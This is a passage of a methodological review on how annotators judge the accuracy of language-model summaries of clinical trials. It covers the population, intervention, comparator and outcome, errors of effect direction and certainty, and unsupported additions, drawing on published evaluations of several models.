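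**Sample size.** It is unclear whether the number of participants is part of the population element. Joseph and colleagues include it in their general description of the element but not among the critical descriptors. Even so, their annotators noted its absence more than once, for example in a summary that described kidney-transplant patients as "people" without saying how many. CONSORT's guidance also varies, as the checklist puts the number randomised under results, but the abstract of *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* groups it with the description of the participants.

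It is probably best to record the number of participants in a separate field, so that missing numbers don't obscure everything else recorded about the population, as they did in the 2023 evaluation of GPT-3. This field can also distinguish the number randomised from the number analysed. If 20 of the 312 people in the trial of drug A had dropped out, "292 people took part" would be inaccurate, even though 292 might be the correct number for the analysis.

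Suppose a trial enrolled older people with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease, which is a moderate loss of kidney function. A plain-language summary that describes them as "older people with type 2 diabetes and kidney failure" is inaccurate about the population, because kidney failure is stage 5. The summary would still pass a quick check against the list, because it includes age and both conditions. "Kidney disease" would be true but underspecified for a prescriber, because it covers everything from slight damage to dialysis. "Moderate kidney disease" would be specific enough for nearly any reader.

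Summaries sometimes describe the population more accurately than the intervention or outcome. *The patient is more dead than alive* (Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 100 summaries from each of two older models, BART and LED, with each summary synthesizing many studies. The patient group was correct in 83% of BART's summaries and 86% of LED's. Outcomes were correct in 79% and 68%, and interventions in 66% and 63%.

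Two differences probably explain the reversal. Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether the summary named the same patients as the reviewers' own conclusion, without using a checklist of demographic details. The models also received the review's background section, which states its question, and 91% of BART's summaries and 85% of LED's closely resembled that section. A model that repeats the question will often get the patients right, even if it misreads the evidence.

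### Intervention

Clinical researchers have a detailed checklist for describing treatments, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication (TIDieR). Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues (2014), in *Better reporting of interventions*, developed it so that clinicians and other researchers could repeat a treatment from its published description. Its 12 items cover:

- the name of the intervention and the reason for it;
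- the materials and procedures;
- who provided it, how and where;
- when participants received it, and how much;
- any tailoring to individuals, and any changes during the study;
- how the researchers checked that people followed the plan, and how far they did.

A 150-word summary can't cover all this, and most readers don't need it to, because deciding whether a treatment is relevant to them takes much less information than delivering it. For a drug, a prescriber mainly needs the name, the dose, the schedule and the duration. For counselling or exercise, the number and length of sessions take the place of the dose, and it may matter whether a psychologist or a trained volunteer ran them. Hoffmann and colleagues also distinguish essential features from incidental ones such as the colour of a capsule, which even a full report can omit.

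The source often lacks these details. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an analysis of 262 chemotherapy trials in which only 11% gave complete details of the treatments and 16% did not report how patients received the drugs. In another analysis, 67% of descriptions of drug treatments were adequate, compared with 29% for other treatments. Abstracts must have more of these gaps than full reports do.

Some details matter to every reader because the trial compared them. In one of Joseph and colleagues' examples, 40 patients with an acute psychotic disorder received either 20 mg or 5 mg of haloperidol a day. GPT-4 described the doses as "bigger or smaller amounts" of the drug, and the annotator rated the intervention as vague because the phrase could mean any doses. If the trial had compared haloperidol with placebo, the same phrase would have been a minor fault in a summary for patients.

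A summary can also omit the drug's name. In a hepatitis C trial, all the patients took peginterferon and ribavirin, and the researchers compared 24 weeks of treatment with 48. Alpaca's summary gave both durations, which distinguished the two groups as the list of critical descriptors requires, but it named neither drug. The annotator still rated it as missing critical information, because the "treatment regimen" could have been any treatment.

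Llama-2 got the timing wrong in its summary of a trial of dexmedetomidine, a sedative. One group received the drug before the spinal anaesthetic and the other received it after. Llama-2 wrote that the study looked at two ways of giving it before the anaesthetic, which leaves out the difference the researchers were testing.

"A daily tablet of drug A for six months" is hard to classify as a summary of 10 mg daily for 26 weeks. An annotator who applies the definitions strictly has to call the intervention inaccurate, because nothing in the source supports "tablet". Drug A could be an injection, which would matter to a patient who would refuse injections. The rest of the summary is a fair plain-language version, since six months is close enough to 26 weeks and a patient may not need the dose.

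Otmakhova and colleagues treat general terms more strictly. If a summary replaces the review's "acetaminophen" with "analgesics", they count an error, because the finding should not extend to other drugs. Under the rule given earlier for drug classes, the term would usually be underspecified. The two rules conflict less than they appear to, because Otmakhova and colleagues were judging the conclusions of reviews, which tend to be general claims about a treatment.

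An example from Otmakhova and colleagues shows why annotators need medical knowledge to apply either rule. The review was about nedocromil sodium, an asthma drug, and the model wrote "inhaled corticosteroids". They list this as an overly generic term, but nedocromil is not a corticosteroid, so the summary named the wrong class.

### Comparator

The published schemes handle the comparator in three ways. Shaib and colleagues made it part of the intervention and mentioned it only as one possible reason for calling the intervention underspecified. Otmakhova and colleagues left it out. In their material the comparator was usually a placebo or no treatment, which writers tend to imply, and only about 20% of the review abstracts they examined named it. Joseph and colleagues rated it separately.

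Leaving out the comparator makes sense for the review conclusions, because an annotator can't check it against the source when four out of five sources don't name one. The abstract of a single trial usually names the comparator, so the choice of form affects how many faults annotators find there.

In the GPT-3 evaluation, annotators cited a missing comparator for only two of 100 technical summaries and two of 100 plain ones. Problems with the comparator seem far more common in Joseph and colleagues' ratings, where GPT-4 averaged 3.20 out of 4. A rating can fall at most 3 points below the maximum, so at least 0.80 ÷ 3, or about 27%, of the ratings must have been below 4. At most 27% of the comparators can have been missing altogether, because each missing one loses the full 3 points. Both limits are about 43% for Llama-2 and 19% for Alpaca.

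The two studies used different models and prompts, but the form probably accounts for much of the gap. Shaib and colleagues' annotators could record a missing comparator only after they had marked the intervention as underspecified. Anyone who thought the intervention was well described would have chosen "accurate" and never reached the question about the comparator.

When a summary omits the comparator, readers tend to assume a different one. In the nicotine vaccine trial, 24.6% of the vaccinated people with the strongest antibody response stopped smoking for eight weeks, compared with 12.0% of those on placebo. In GPT-4's summary, people who took the vaccine and produced many antibodies "were more successful in quitting smoking", with no mention of placebo. Most readers would assume that these people did better than vaccinated people who produced fewer antibodies, which is a different finding.

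GPT-4's summary of the folate study from the first section had a similar fault. GPT-4 left out the group that received general healthy-eating advice, so the only remaining comparison was between people with the risk gene and people without it. The researchers assigned the advice at random but could not assign genes, so this comparison lacks the protection against bias that randomisation provides. It also can't support GPT-4's conclusion that knowing about the gene didn't make people eat better, because in the summary both carriers and non-carriers had learned their results.

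A summary can mislead readers about the comparator even when it copies the abstract's wording. One abstract describes a trial in which 261 patients with a form of high blood pressure in the lungs received riociguat or placebo. Alpaca's summary copied, word for word, a sentence saying that the researchers compared the drug's effects in patients whose disease was inoperable and in patients whose disease had persisted or returned after surgery, but it left out the placebo. A reader could easily conclude that the trial compared two kinds of patient.

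A summary may also mention the comparator but describe it too vaguely. Hoffmann and colleagues apply the TIDieR checklist to control groups as well, and they reject "usual care" as a sufficient description. They note that a treatment can appear more effective when the control group receives very little care. If the abstract says that usual care meant monthly visits to a nurse, a summary that says only "usual care" is underspecified for a clinician.

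Joseph and colleagues describe a borderline case in which GPT-4 wrote "saltwater" where the abstract had "saline", and the annotator rated the comparator as vague. But "saltwater" is a reasonable everyday word for saline, and a lay reader would gain more from learning that it was used as an inactive treatment.

Leaving out the comparator can also make the result wrong. Suppose a summary says "HbA1c fell by 0.6 percentage points in people who took drug A", but 0.6 was the difference between the drug and placebo groups. If HbA1c fell by 0.2 points on placebo, it fell by 0.8 on drug A, and the sentence is false. Annotators should record the missing comparator and also mark the result as unsupported. If they record only the missing comparator, someone correcting the summary might happen to fix the result by adding "compared with placebo", or might add a separate sentence about the placebo group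 and leave the wrong figure in place.

### Outcome

The five-part definition of an outcome that Hopewell and colleagues use goes back to a framework that Zarin and colleagues proposed in 2011 for ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, revised that framework by trying it out on 3,424 outcomes from 225 registered trials. Their version has six elements, shown here for drug A:

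| Element of the definition | Primary outcome in the trial of drug A |
|---|---|
| Domain | Blood sugar control |
| Specific measurement | HbA1c |
| Specific metric | Change since the start of the trial |
| Cutoff, if any | None |
| Variable type | Continuous |
| Time point | Week 26 |

Ying and colleagues define an outcome as the value for each participant. In their definition, they therefore replaced the group mean, which describes how researchers combine those values, with the cutoff and the variable type.

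Rewording a trial's finding in plain language can easily introduce a cutoff that the trial didn't report. "More people on drug A got their blood sugar under control" is inaccurate about the outcome because it describes how many people fell below some threshold, and the trial of drug A reported no such number. An average can fall by 0.6 points while few people cross the threshold, if most started far above it.

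Researchers registering a trial need to specify all the elements, because a gap lets them choose among results later. Ying and colleagues give the example of a registered outcome that consists of a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and four time points, a description that up to 27 different results could fit. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* calls it inappropriate to enter only a broad domain such as "pain" or "depression" as an outcome's title on ClinicalTrials.gov. A summary's reader needs less detail, and in a summary for patients, "pain after three months" may be enough.

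A description can be too vague even in a summary for patients. In one of Joseph and colleagues' borderline cases, researchers used a standard questionnaire to measure men's quality of life, and GPT-4 wrote that the men "felt better". The annotator rated the outcome as vague because this wording leaves unclear what had improved. "Reported a better quality of life" is just as easy to read and much closer to the abstract.

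**Primary and secondary outcomes.** Ying and colleagues do not count an outcome's priority as part of its definition, whereas Joseph and colleagues treat the primary outcomes as the only critical descriptor. These positions are compatible because they address different questions. HbA1c at week 26 is the same outcome whether it is primary or secondary, but a summary writer must choose which outcomes to include, and the primary one has the strongest case for inclusion. Joseph and colleagues warn that nobody can draw conclusions from a summary without it.

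The abstract may not identify the primary outcome. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* examined 182 abstracts and found that 90.1% gave the interventions for each group, but only 5.5% clearly defined the primary outcome. Similarly, *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts* found that fewer than 20% of trial abstracts in ten nursing journals gave the outcomes in their methods section. The EQUATOR Network's online guidance, *1b. Structured Abstract*, cites a review of ten studies that found abstracts improved after CONSORT published its checklist for them, but abstracts in these two fields evidently still needed much improvement.

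Annotators therefore need a rule for abstracts that don't identify a primary outcome. They could use the outcome named in the trial's stated objective, since 98.9% of the dentistry abstracts gave an objective. If the objective is too broad to name a specific outcome, such as "to assess efficacy", they could then check the trial's registry entry.

Many trials measure several outcomes, and a short summary can't always include them all. Joseph and colleagues let annotators rate the outcome as accurate even if the summary left out some measures, as long as those measures were not critical and the abstract did not mention them again. Annotators recorded separately whether the summary covered every outcome, so they could note an incomplete list without lowering the accuracy rating.

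Deciding what is critical still takes judgement. Llama-2's summary of a malaria trial gave only one result, which of two drugs was better at preventing recurrence. The annotator rated the outcome as missing critical information because the summary did not mention side effects, time to recovery or survival. Another annotator might have accepted it because recurrence was the result on which the abstract compared the drugs.

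"Drug A lowered HbA1c more than placebo after 26 weeks" is a hard case because it gives the primary outcome in full but omits severe hypoglycaemia. The abstract reports a result for hypoglycaemia, so the exception for measures that the abstract does not mention again doesn't apply. Hypoglycaemia is also a possible harm, and CONSORT's list for abstracts includes important harms. The outcome is therefore underspecified for both patients and prescribers. Omitting the primary outcome instead is worse. "Drug A did not cause significantly more severe hypoglycaemia than placebo" leaves out whether the drug did what the researchers hoped, and would rate no higher than 2 on Joseph and colleagues' scale.

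### Studies that lack an element

Some abstracts have no comparator, or no intervention in the usual sense. Shaib et al. and Joseph et al. both let annotators mark such an element "not applicable". Any average has to exclude these answers.

Otmakhova and colleagues define the elements broadly enough to cover reviews that aren't about treatments. Of the reviews they examined, 78% concerned treatments and 12% concerned the causes of disease. In a review of why some patients respond badly to a therapy, they treat a risk factor such as young age as the intervention and the response to therapy as the outcome. In a study of prognosis, they treat the disease as the intervention. This lets annotators check every summary for the same three elements, but "intervention" no longer means something researchers did to people.

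Even when annotators can choose "not applicable", it isn't always clear when they should. One abstract in Joseph and colleagues' collection describes a listening study whose groups differed in age. GPT-4 wrote that the researchers tested younger and older adults with "a special brain test". An annotator took the group aged 41 to 61 as the comparator and rated it as vague. Researchers can't assign participants to an age group, so "not applicable" would have been at least as defensible. Written instructions should state whether a comparison between existing groups counts, because otherwise one annotator will record a fault and another won't.

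## Errors in results, certainty and added statements

A summary can describe all four elements correctly and still misreport what the trial found. Suppose a summary of the trial of drug A begins: "Adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease took either 10 mg of drug A a day or a placebo for 26 weeks, and researchers measured HbA1c and severe hypoglycaemia." An annotator would mark every element as correct. The next sentence could still go wrong in several ways:

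| Next sentence of the summary | Error |
|---|---|
| "HbA1c rose 0.6 percentage points more on drug A than on placebo." | Direction: a benefit has become a harm |
| "HbA1c fell 6 percentage points more on drug A than on placebo." | Size: the figure is ten times too large |
| "The trial proved beyond doubt that drug A lowers HbA1c." | Certainty: one trial of 312 people can't prove this |
| "Drug A does not cause severe hypoglycaemia." | Certainty: the trial found no significant difference, which is a weaker finding |
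| "Drug A also protects the kidneys." | Added information: the trial did not measure this |

To catch misreported results, Joseph and colleagues gave their annotators the passages from each abstract that stated a finding. The annotators rated the summary's version of each finding as accurate, vague or slightly inaccurate, inaccurate, or not mentioned. This method can't catch the claim about the kidneys, because the abstract has no finding to compare it with. Annotators can catch that error only by checking what the model added.

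### Direction of effect

The direction of effect is whether a treatment helps, harms or makes no difference. Joseph and colleagues give an example of a summary that reversed it, from a trial comparing keyhole with open surgery for a blocked kidney. Patients needed an average of 107 mg of the painkiller diclofenac after keyhole surgery and 682 mg after open surgery. Llama-2's summary had the right operation and outcome but the comparison was backwards. It read that the keyhole operation "needs more medicine to help with pain".

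An older classification labelled each result by whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. Otmakhova and colleagues replaced these labels with positive effect, negative effect and no effect, because the old ones depended on wording. In one of their examples, the experts concluded that non-invasive ventilation (breathing support through a mask) had a great advantage in "reducing mortality", while the model wrote that it was associated with "an improvement in mortality". Both mean that fewer patients died, but an annotator using the old labels would mark the first as a decrease and the second as an increase, and so record an error where there was none.

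The new labels also suit questions that don't involve an increase or decrease, such as how well a diagnostic test works. Their disadvantage is that annotators must know which change is good for the patient. Weight loss is a benefit in a trial of an obesity drug, but usually a bad sign in people with advanced cancer.

### Certainty

Certainty is how strongly the summary asserts a finding. Otmakhova and colleagues call it modality and distinguish five levels, applied here to drug A:

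| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Strong claim | "High-quality evidence indicates that drug A lowers HbA1c." |
| Moderate claim | "Drug A lowers HbA1c." |
| Weak claim | "Drug A may lower HbA1c." |
| No evidence | "There is insufficient evidence to tell whether drug A lowers HbA1c." |
| No claim | "This review assesses the effect of drug A on HbA1c." |

They also count words such as "considerably" and "remarkable" as signs of a strong claim. That seems questionable, because those words describe the size of an effect, and a writer can report a large effect without being certain of it.

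Certainty is separate from statistical significance. A small or biased trial can produce a significant result that supports only a weak claim. If every trial in a review reports a significant effect but the effects point in opposite directions, the reviewers may be unable to conclude anything. There can also be strong evidence that a treatment makes no difference. One review that Otmakhova and colleagues quote concluded this about acupuncture compared with sham acupuncture.

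The most important distinction on this scale is between no evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect. In the first case, the research doesn't show whether the treatment makes a difference. In the second, it is precise enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

The trial of drug A illustrates the first case. Suppose each group had 156 people, and severe hypoglycaemia occurred in four people on drug A and two on placebo. The estimated risk on drug A is twice as high, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 11. The data are compatible with drug A either more than halving the risk or multiplying it by ten. If a much larger trial had 10,000 people in each group and 200 in each had an episode, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2, and a writer could fairly report that drug A makes little or no difference to the risk. Researchers would report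 in both trials that the groups "did not differ significantly", so an annotator needs the numbers as well as that phrase.

Otmakhova and colleagues suggest using wording to distinguish statements of no effect from statements of insufficient evidence. A writer can weaken a statement of no effect by adding "probably", as in "drug A probably has no effect on severe hypoglycaemia". "There is insufficient evidence" can't be weakened this way because it already expresses how certain the writer is. Some of their annotators still had trouble telling the two apart, because the wording can be ambiguous. For example, they classify "no clear long-term benefits or harms were demonstrated" as a statement of no effect, though many readers would take it to mean that the effect is unknown.

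Models also confuse a lack of evidence for an effect with evidence of no effect. Shaib and colleagues reproduce a review of whether steroids given around the time an embryo implants help women having fertility treatment. The reviewers found "insufficient evidence" that the drugs influenced clinical outcomes. GPT-3 wrote that the drugs do "not have a significant effect on pregnancy or implantation rates", which a patient could easily take to mean that they don't work.

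Smaller shifts in certainty are harder to label. One abstract called keyhole kidney surgery "an emerging standard of care", and GPT-4 wrote that doctors "think the camera surgery is becoming the best choice". Joseph and colleagues class this as an exaggeration but accept that some readers would tolerate it as part of a simple style. Their annotators often disagreed about contradictions, largely because of cases like this.

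### Conclusions from many trials

Direction and certainty are harder to get right when a model summarises many trials, because trials of the same treatment often disagree. In *MS²*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) assembled about 20,000 systematic reviews and the 470,000 studies those reviews cited. They trained models to write each review's conclusion from its stated question and the studies' abstracts. An automatic classifier gave the individual studies the same direction as their review only 53.8% of the time, so a model that follows only one study will often be wrong.

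Two annotators labelled the main direction of the model's conclusion and of the experts' conclusion for a sample of 150 reviews. They excluded 17 because the experts' text contained no statement about effectiveness. The other 133 were distributed as follows:

| Model's conclusion | Experts: positive effect | Experts: no effect | Experts: negative effect | Experts: insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
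| Positive effect | 56 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| No effect | 13 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Negative effect | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Insufficient evidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Unusable | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 82 | 5 | 7 | 39 |

The model agreed with the experts in 67 of the 133 reviews, or about half. A program that wrote "positive effect" every time would have agreed in 82.

Many of the disagreements are about certainty. The experts found insufficient evidence in 39 reviews, and the model preserved that conclusion in only five. It reported a benefit in 19 and no effect in ten. The labels may also have caused a few disagreements, because the annotators' form called a positive effect "increases", which leaves it unclear how to label a fall in mortality.

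Otmakhova and colleagues evaluated the same models a year later and found the direction correct in about three quarters of the summaries, but the certainty correct in fewer than half. The two studies' figures for direction differ partly because Otmakhova and colleagues judged direction only where both texts made a claim, which excludes every review with insufficient evidence. When the models got the certainty wrong, they were most often too cautious, reporting "insufficient evidence" where the experts had made a weak or moderate claim. In the 2021 sample, the opposite error was more common.

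These models were small and trained for the task. GPT-3 wrote more fluently but had a similar problem. As the first section described, the inputs supported most of its syntheses, but fewer than half of the syntheses agreed with the experts' conclusions.

In an example from Shaib and colleagues, a review examined whether adding the drug felbamate helps people whose epilepsy has resisted other drugs. Two of the three trials concluded that it was effective and safe, and the third found no significant reduction in seizures. The reviewers cited flaws in the trials' methods, the small number of studies and differences in what they measured, and found "no reliable evidence to support the use of felbamate". GPT-3's summary called felbamate "an effective and safe add-on therapy", which two of its three inputs support. To reach the reviewers' conclusion, a model would have had to judge the quality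 of the trials, and GPT-3 had only short summaries of their abstracts.

Annotators rated the strength of each conclusion on a four-step scale:

- not enough evidence to draw any meaningful conclusion;
- marginal or insignificant benefit;
- a possible marginal benefit;
- substantial help.

On this scale, GPT-3's syntheses reported a benefit more often than the experts did. The scale is rough, though, because it combines the direction of an effect with certainty and has no option for harm, so annotators could not record that a drug increased deaths.

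### AI agents in 2026

Newer systems can search for the evidence themselves. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and research agents on questions from 268 Cochrane reviews, all published after the models' training data ended. The systems could search the web. To stop them from finding and copying the answer in the main test, the researchers blocked the review itself, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results published after the review.

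The researchers split each conclusion into single facts. A language model, which they had checked against doctors' labels, then judged whether the Cochrane review supported each fact, contradicted it or did neither. They calculated two scores:

- **Precision** is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it does not contradict. If a conclusion has ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts two, its precision is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
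- **Recall** is the share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that the system's conclusion also contains. A fact counts only if the certainty matches, along with any comparison group that the experts named.

F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is low if either score is low. The best of the eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 with the review blocked and 0.508 without the block. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newer models the researchers added, scored 0.411 with the block. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as a system's output, so the scoring method explains little of the shortfall.

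Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. These percentages partly reflect length, because a conclusion with dozens of facts has many chances to include a wrong one. Tools already in public use did no better, although they could have found the review itself. Contradictions appeared in 50.8% of conclusions from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 56.3% from Google's AI Overview and 59% from its AI Mode.

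Systems reversed the effects of treatments, misjudged the quality of the evidence and drew conclusions that were too broad. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 runs to find where the errors arose. In 18, the system made errors when combining the evidence, such as overstating findings described in a source as "very uncertain" or giving effect sizes that appeared in no source it had retrieved. Only six runs had errors in finding or choosing sources.

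Models seem to do better with one paper at a time. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, asked four models to fill in a long questionnaire about each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Two Gemini models were too lenient and often judged that a paper met a criterion for causation when the experts did not. All four were weakest at judging methods and at noticing contradictions within a paper. A reviewer needs both skills when trials conflict, so the results are compatible with those of Jung and colleagues.

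### Added information

Plain-language summaries need some added explanation. In *PLAINQAFACT*, You and Guo (2025) measured how much human authors add, using 200 plain-language summaries, mainly of Cochrane reviews. Annotators compared each sentence with the scientific abstract by the same authors and found that 1,213 of 2,740 sentences (44%) introduced content that the abstract lacked. The share is probably lower in ordinary summaries, because You and Guo chose the most readable ones from a larger collection.

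Only 92 of the added sentences gave definitions or examples. Another 533 gave background, and 512 described methods or results, which the reviews' authors presumably took from the full review. You and Guo assumed that all the added sentences were true because the reviews' authors had written them. An annotator with only the abstract would have found no support for the 512 sentences about methods or results.

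Annotators can check an added statement about general medical knowledge, such as what HbA1c measures, in a textbook. They need a report of the trial to check a statement about the trial itself, such as how many people dropped out. If the abstract doesn't contain that information, they should look in the full article or the registry before calling the statement false. If the model was given only the abstract, a figure that doesn't appear there could be correct only by chance.

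Joseph and colleagues describe four kinds of addition:

| Kind | Example | Annotator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary elaboration | An explanation of whiplash | Factual |
| Substituting elaboration | "Wisdom teeth" for "third molars" | Factual |
| Nonsensical hallucination | Advice that a morphine injection could help "granny or grandpa" with arthritis | Not factual |
| Jumping to conclusions | A statement that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones" | Not factual |

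The annotator who rejected the morphine advice noted that the information was "technically true" but not good advice. The "not factual" label therefore covers some additions that are unsafe or inappropriate but not strictly false.

In the raloxifene example, the source sentence gave only the study's aim, which was to find out whether the drug had this effect in diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 presented the aim as a finding and left out the rats. Otmakhova and colleagues would call the first change an error of certainty, because the source sentence did not claim that the drug had the effect. To avoid counting such an error twice, a project could record it under results if the source addresses the same question, and as an addition only if the source does not.

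The table gives the number of non-factual additions in each model's 115 summaries, along with the number of contradictions, which annotators marked separately:

| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual additions | 8 | 53 | 57 |
| Summaries with at least one | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Contradictions of the abstract | 11 | 16 | 36 |
| Summaries with at least one | 8.7% | 10.4% | 25.2% |

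The 31.3% is the share of GPT-4's summaries (36 of 115), although the paper's text once describes it as a share of GPT-4's additions. Alpaca added little because it mostly copied. GPT-4 contradicted the abstract much less often than Llama-2 but made nearly as many non-factual additions, so checking only for contradictions would have made GPT-4 look safer than it was. The counts of additions may be slightly high because, when two annotators read the same summary, an addition counted if either marked it as non-factual.

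### Summaries for clinicians, patients and payers

*Faithful by Design*, the 2026 evaluation in which unsupported claims scored worst, covered summaries for clinicians, patients and payers, meaning insurers and others who decide which treatments to fund. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for all three audiences, which produced 1,800 summaries. The evaluation scored six dimensions from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful):

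| Dimension | What a faithful summary does |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Gives effect sizes, percentages and other numbers correctly |
| Outcome coverage | Includes the primary outcomes and omits nothing important |
| Risk and safety | Reports side effects accurately and in proportion |
| Statistical integrity | Conveys significance and confidence intervals correctly |
| Unsupported claims | Makes no claim beyond what the trial's data support |
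| Selective reporting | Balances favourable and unfavourable findings |

The dimensions don't correspond to the four elements. A wrong comparator doesn't clearly fall under any dimension, and a reversed or exaggerated result could lower the scores on several.

One annotator scored 51 pairs of trial records and summaries, less than 3% of the total. Statistical integrity averaged 2.73 and selective reporting 2.71, compared with 1.55 for unsupported claims. An average of 1.55 means that at least 23 of the 51 summaries (45%) received the lowest score, so the problem affected many summaries. With only one annotator, it is impossible to tell how much the scores reflect one person's idea of what counts as unsupported.

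That 45% is not comparable with the 31.3% of GPT-4's summaries in Joseph and colleagues' collection that contained a non-factual addition. Their annotators accepted true explanations. In the 2026 evaluation, the prompts restricted the models to the trial record, and the dimension has no separate category for true additions, so a correct sentence about how a drug works could count against a summary.

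The design may also have encouraged unsupported claims. Summaries for clinicians were supposed to help with decisions about dosing, side effects and patient selection, but the record supplied to the models had only seven fields: the title, a brief description, the trial's phase, the number of participants, the names of the treatments, the primary outcomes and their results. No field was specifically for doses, side effects or eligibility criteria. The prompts told the models to acknowledge missing information, and a model that filled the gap from general knowledge would have lost marks even where it was right.

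## Whether underspecification should be counted apart from inaccuracy

Suppose a summary of the drug A trial describes the participants as "older adults with diabetes". Depending on the scheme, an annotator would record an omission, record an error, or give a middling mark that could mean either. The case for counting omissions and errors separately rests on four claims:

- A gap and a false statement mislead readers in different ways.
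- They need different remedies.
- A short or plain-language summary has to leave things out, but it never has to contain anything false.
- A merged score hides trade-offs between brevity and truth.

Readers often don't notice that anything is missing, so the claim about misleading them is the weakest. The claim about merged scores is the strongest and should persuade even someone who regards every vague phrase as an error.

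### How gaps and false statements mislead

A reader may notice when a summary is underspecified. A doctor who reads that drug A lowered HbA1c in "older adults with diabetes" may wonder how old they were and open the abstract. If the summary says the comparator was metformin when it was actually placebo, nothing prompts the doctor to check.

But readers fill many gaps without noticing. GPT-4 left the placebo group out of its summary of the nicotine vaccine trial, which could lead readers to assume a different comparison. Missing limits on who took part are just as easy to overlook, since laypeople in the survey by Peters and colleagues thought generic conclusions applied more widely than most scientists did.

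Peters and Chin-Yee give an example from diabetes treatment. The abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the finding on body mass index. The resulting claim is also broader than the abstract's conclusion, which did not mention safety. One annotator could reasonably record several omissions here, and another an inaccuracy.

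Models broaden conclusions in this way far more often than they narrow them. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 medical abstracts that had a restricted conclusion and narrowed 3 of the 20 that had a generalised one. Llama 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed 2. Many of the broader claims contained a hedge such as "suggests" or "may", but Peters and Chin-Yee still consider them a problem, because the original researchers may have avoided a general claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters and Chin-Yee attribute the fault to omitted details in one place and call it a subtle form of hallucination in another, and both descriptions fit.

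A missing detail is less harmful than an error only when readers know it is missing. Most prescribers would notice a missing dose, but far fewer would notice that a summary had left out the participants' kidney disease if it described them only as "older adults with diabetes".

### The case for treating vagueness as error

Otmakhova and colleagues apply their strict rule for drug names to patients and outcomes too, and it forbids narrower terms as well as broader ones.

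The case for this rule is stronger than it first appears, because a trial's result is an average over the people who took part. If drug A lowers HbA1c on average in older adults with kidney disease, it may do nothing for people with healthy kidneys, so the trial does not support the broader claim. It may also do nothing for the women over 80 who took part, so the trial does not support a narrower claim about them either. On this view, the population is part of the finding, and broadening or narrowing it produces a different, untested finding. The same goes for the drug and the outcome, so a summary that uses a vague term for any of them states an untested finding rather than a true one with a detail missing.

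Otmakhova and colleagues also argue that small errors are more dangerous than large ones. A medical professional will probably spot a completely irrelevant answer, but may overlook a small mistake and apply the conclusion to the wrong patients or with the wrong degree of confidence. They therefore rejected grading errors by size and called for "a rigid yes/no scale", on which a summary is correct only if it matches the experts' conclusion in every detail.

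By this standard, the population, intervention and outcome were all correct in 45% of the summaries by BART and 40% of those by LED, the two models they evaluated. Only 9% and 8%, respectively, were factually correct, which also required the right direction of effect and the right certainty. In about half the cases, the review drew several conclusions and the model only one, and the annotator leniently compared the model's conclusion with the closest one in the review.

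These models are long out of date, so the figures have only historical interest as error rates. They do show what a yes/no scale discards. The errors that Otmakhova and colleagues list include:

- "topical agents", where the review covered only new formulations of them;
- "robocat", where the review covered companion robots in general;
- "developing countries" instead of "developed countries";
- a conclusion about laxatives, where the review was about how constipation affects older people's lives.

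The list doesn't include a count for each kind, so terms that were slightly too broad might account for most of BART's 55% failure rate or very little of it. Someone trying to improve the model would need to know which.

It is plausible that small errors do more harm than absurd ones because professionals are more likely to overlook them, but Otmakhova and colleagues did not test which errors professionals overlook. The argument also fits poorly with their scale, which gives both kinds of error the same label and so prevents an evaluator from singling out the small ones.

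The argument from averages applies to claims about what a treatment does, not to reports of what happened in a trial. "Drug A lowered HbA1c in a trial of older adults with diabetes" is true whatever the drug does for people with healthy kidneys. A summary of a single trial, unlike the conclusion of a review, usually contains both general claims and reports. Annotators can apply the strict rule to the claims and still label vague reports as underspecified. Some omissions, such as a missing sample size, don't change the finding. The strict view gives good reason to classify more of the vague statements as inaccurate, but underspecification still needs a separate label.

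### Different remedies

If an annotation records only that a summary describes the population inadequately, the editor has to check for both missing and wrong details. With separate labels, the editor would know whether to add a missing detail from the abstract or to find a wrong one and correct or delete it.

It is less obvious that language models need different remedies for the two faults. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, evaluated a newsletter that sends doctors machine-written summaries of trials in general internal medicine. It used a series of OpenAI models, starting with the version of GPT-3 that Shaib and colleagues had tested. The researchers compared two prompts on 96 randomly chosen abstracts. The baseline prompt was simply "Summarize this abstract". The engineered prompt listed the elements to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract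 did not report. One reviewer then checked the summaries against the abstracts:

| Detail | Accurate with baseline prompt | Accurate with engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
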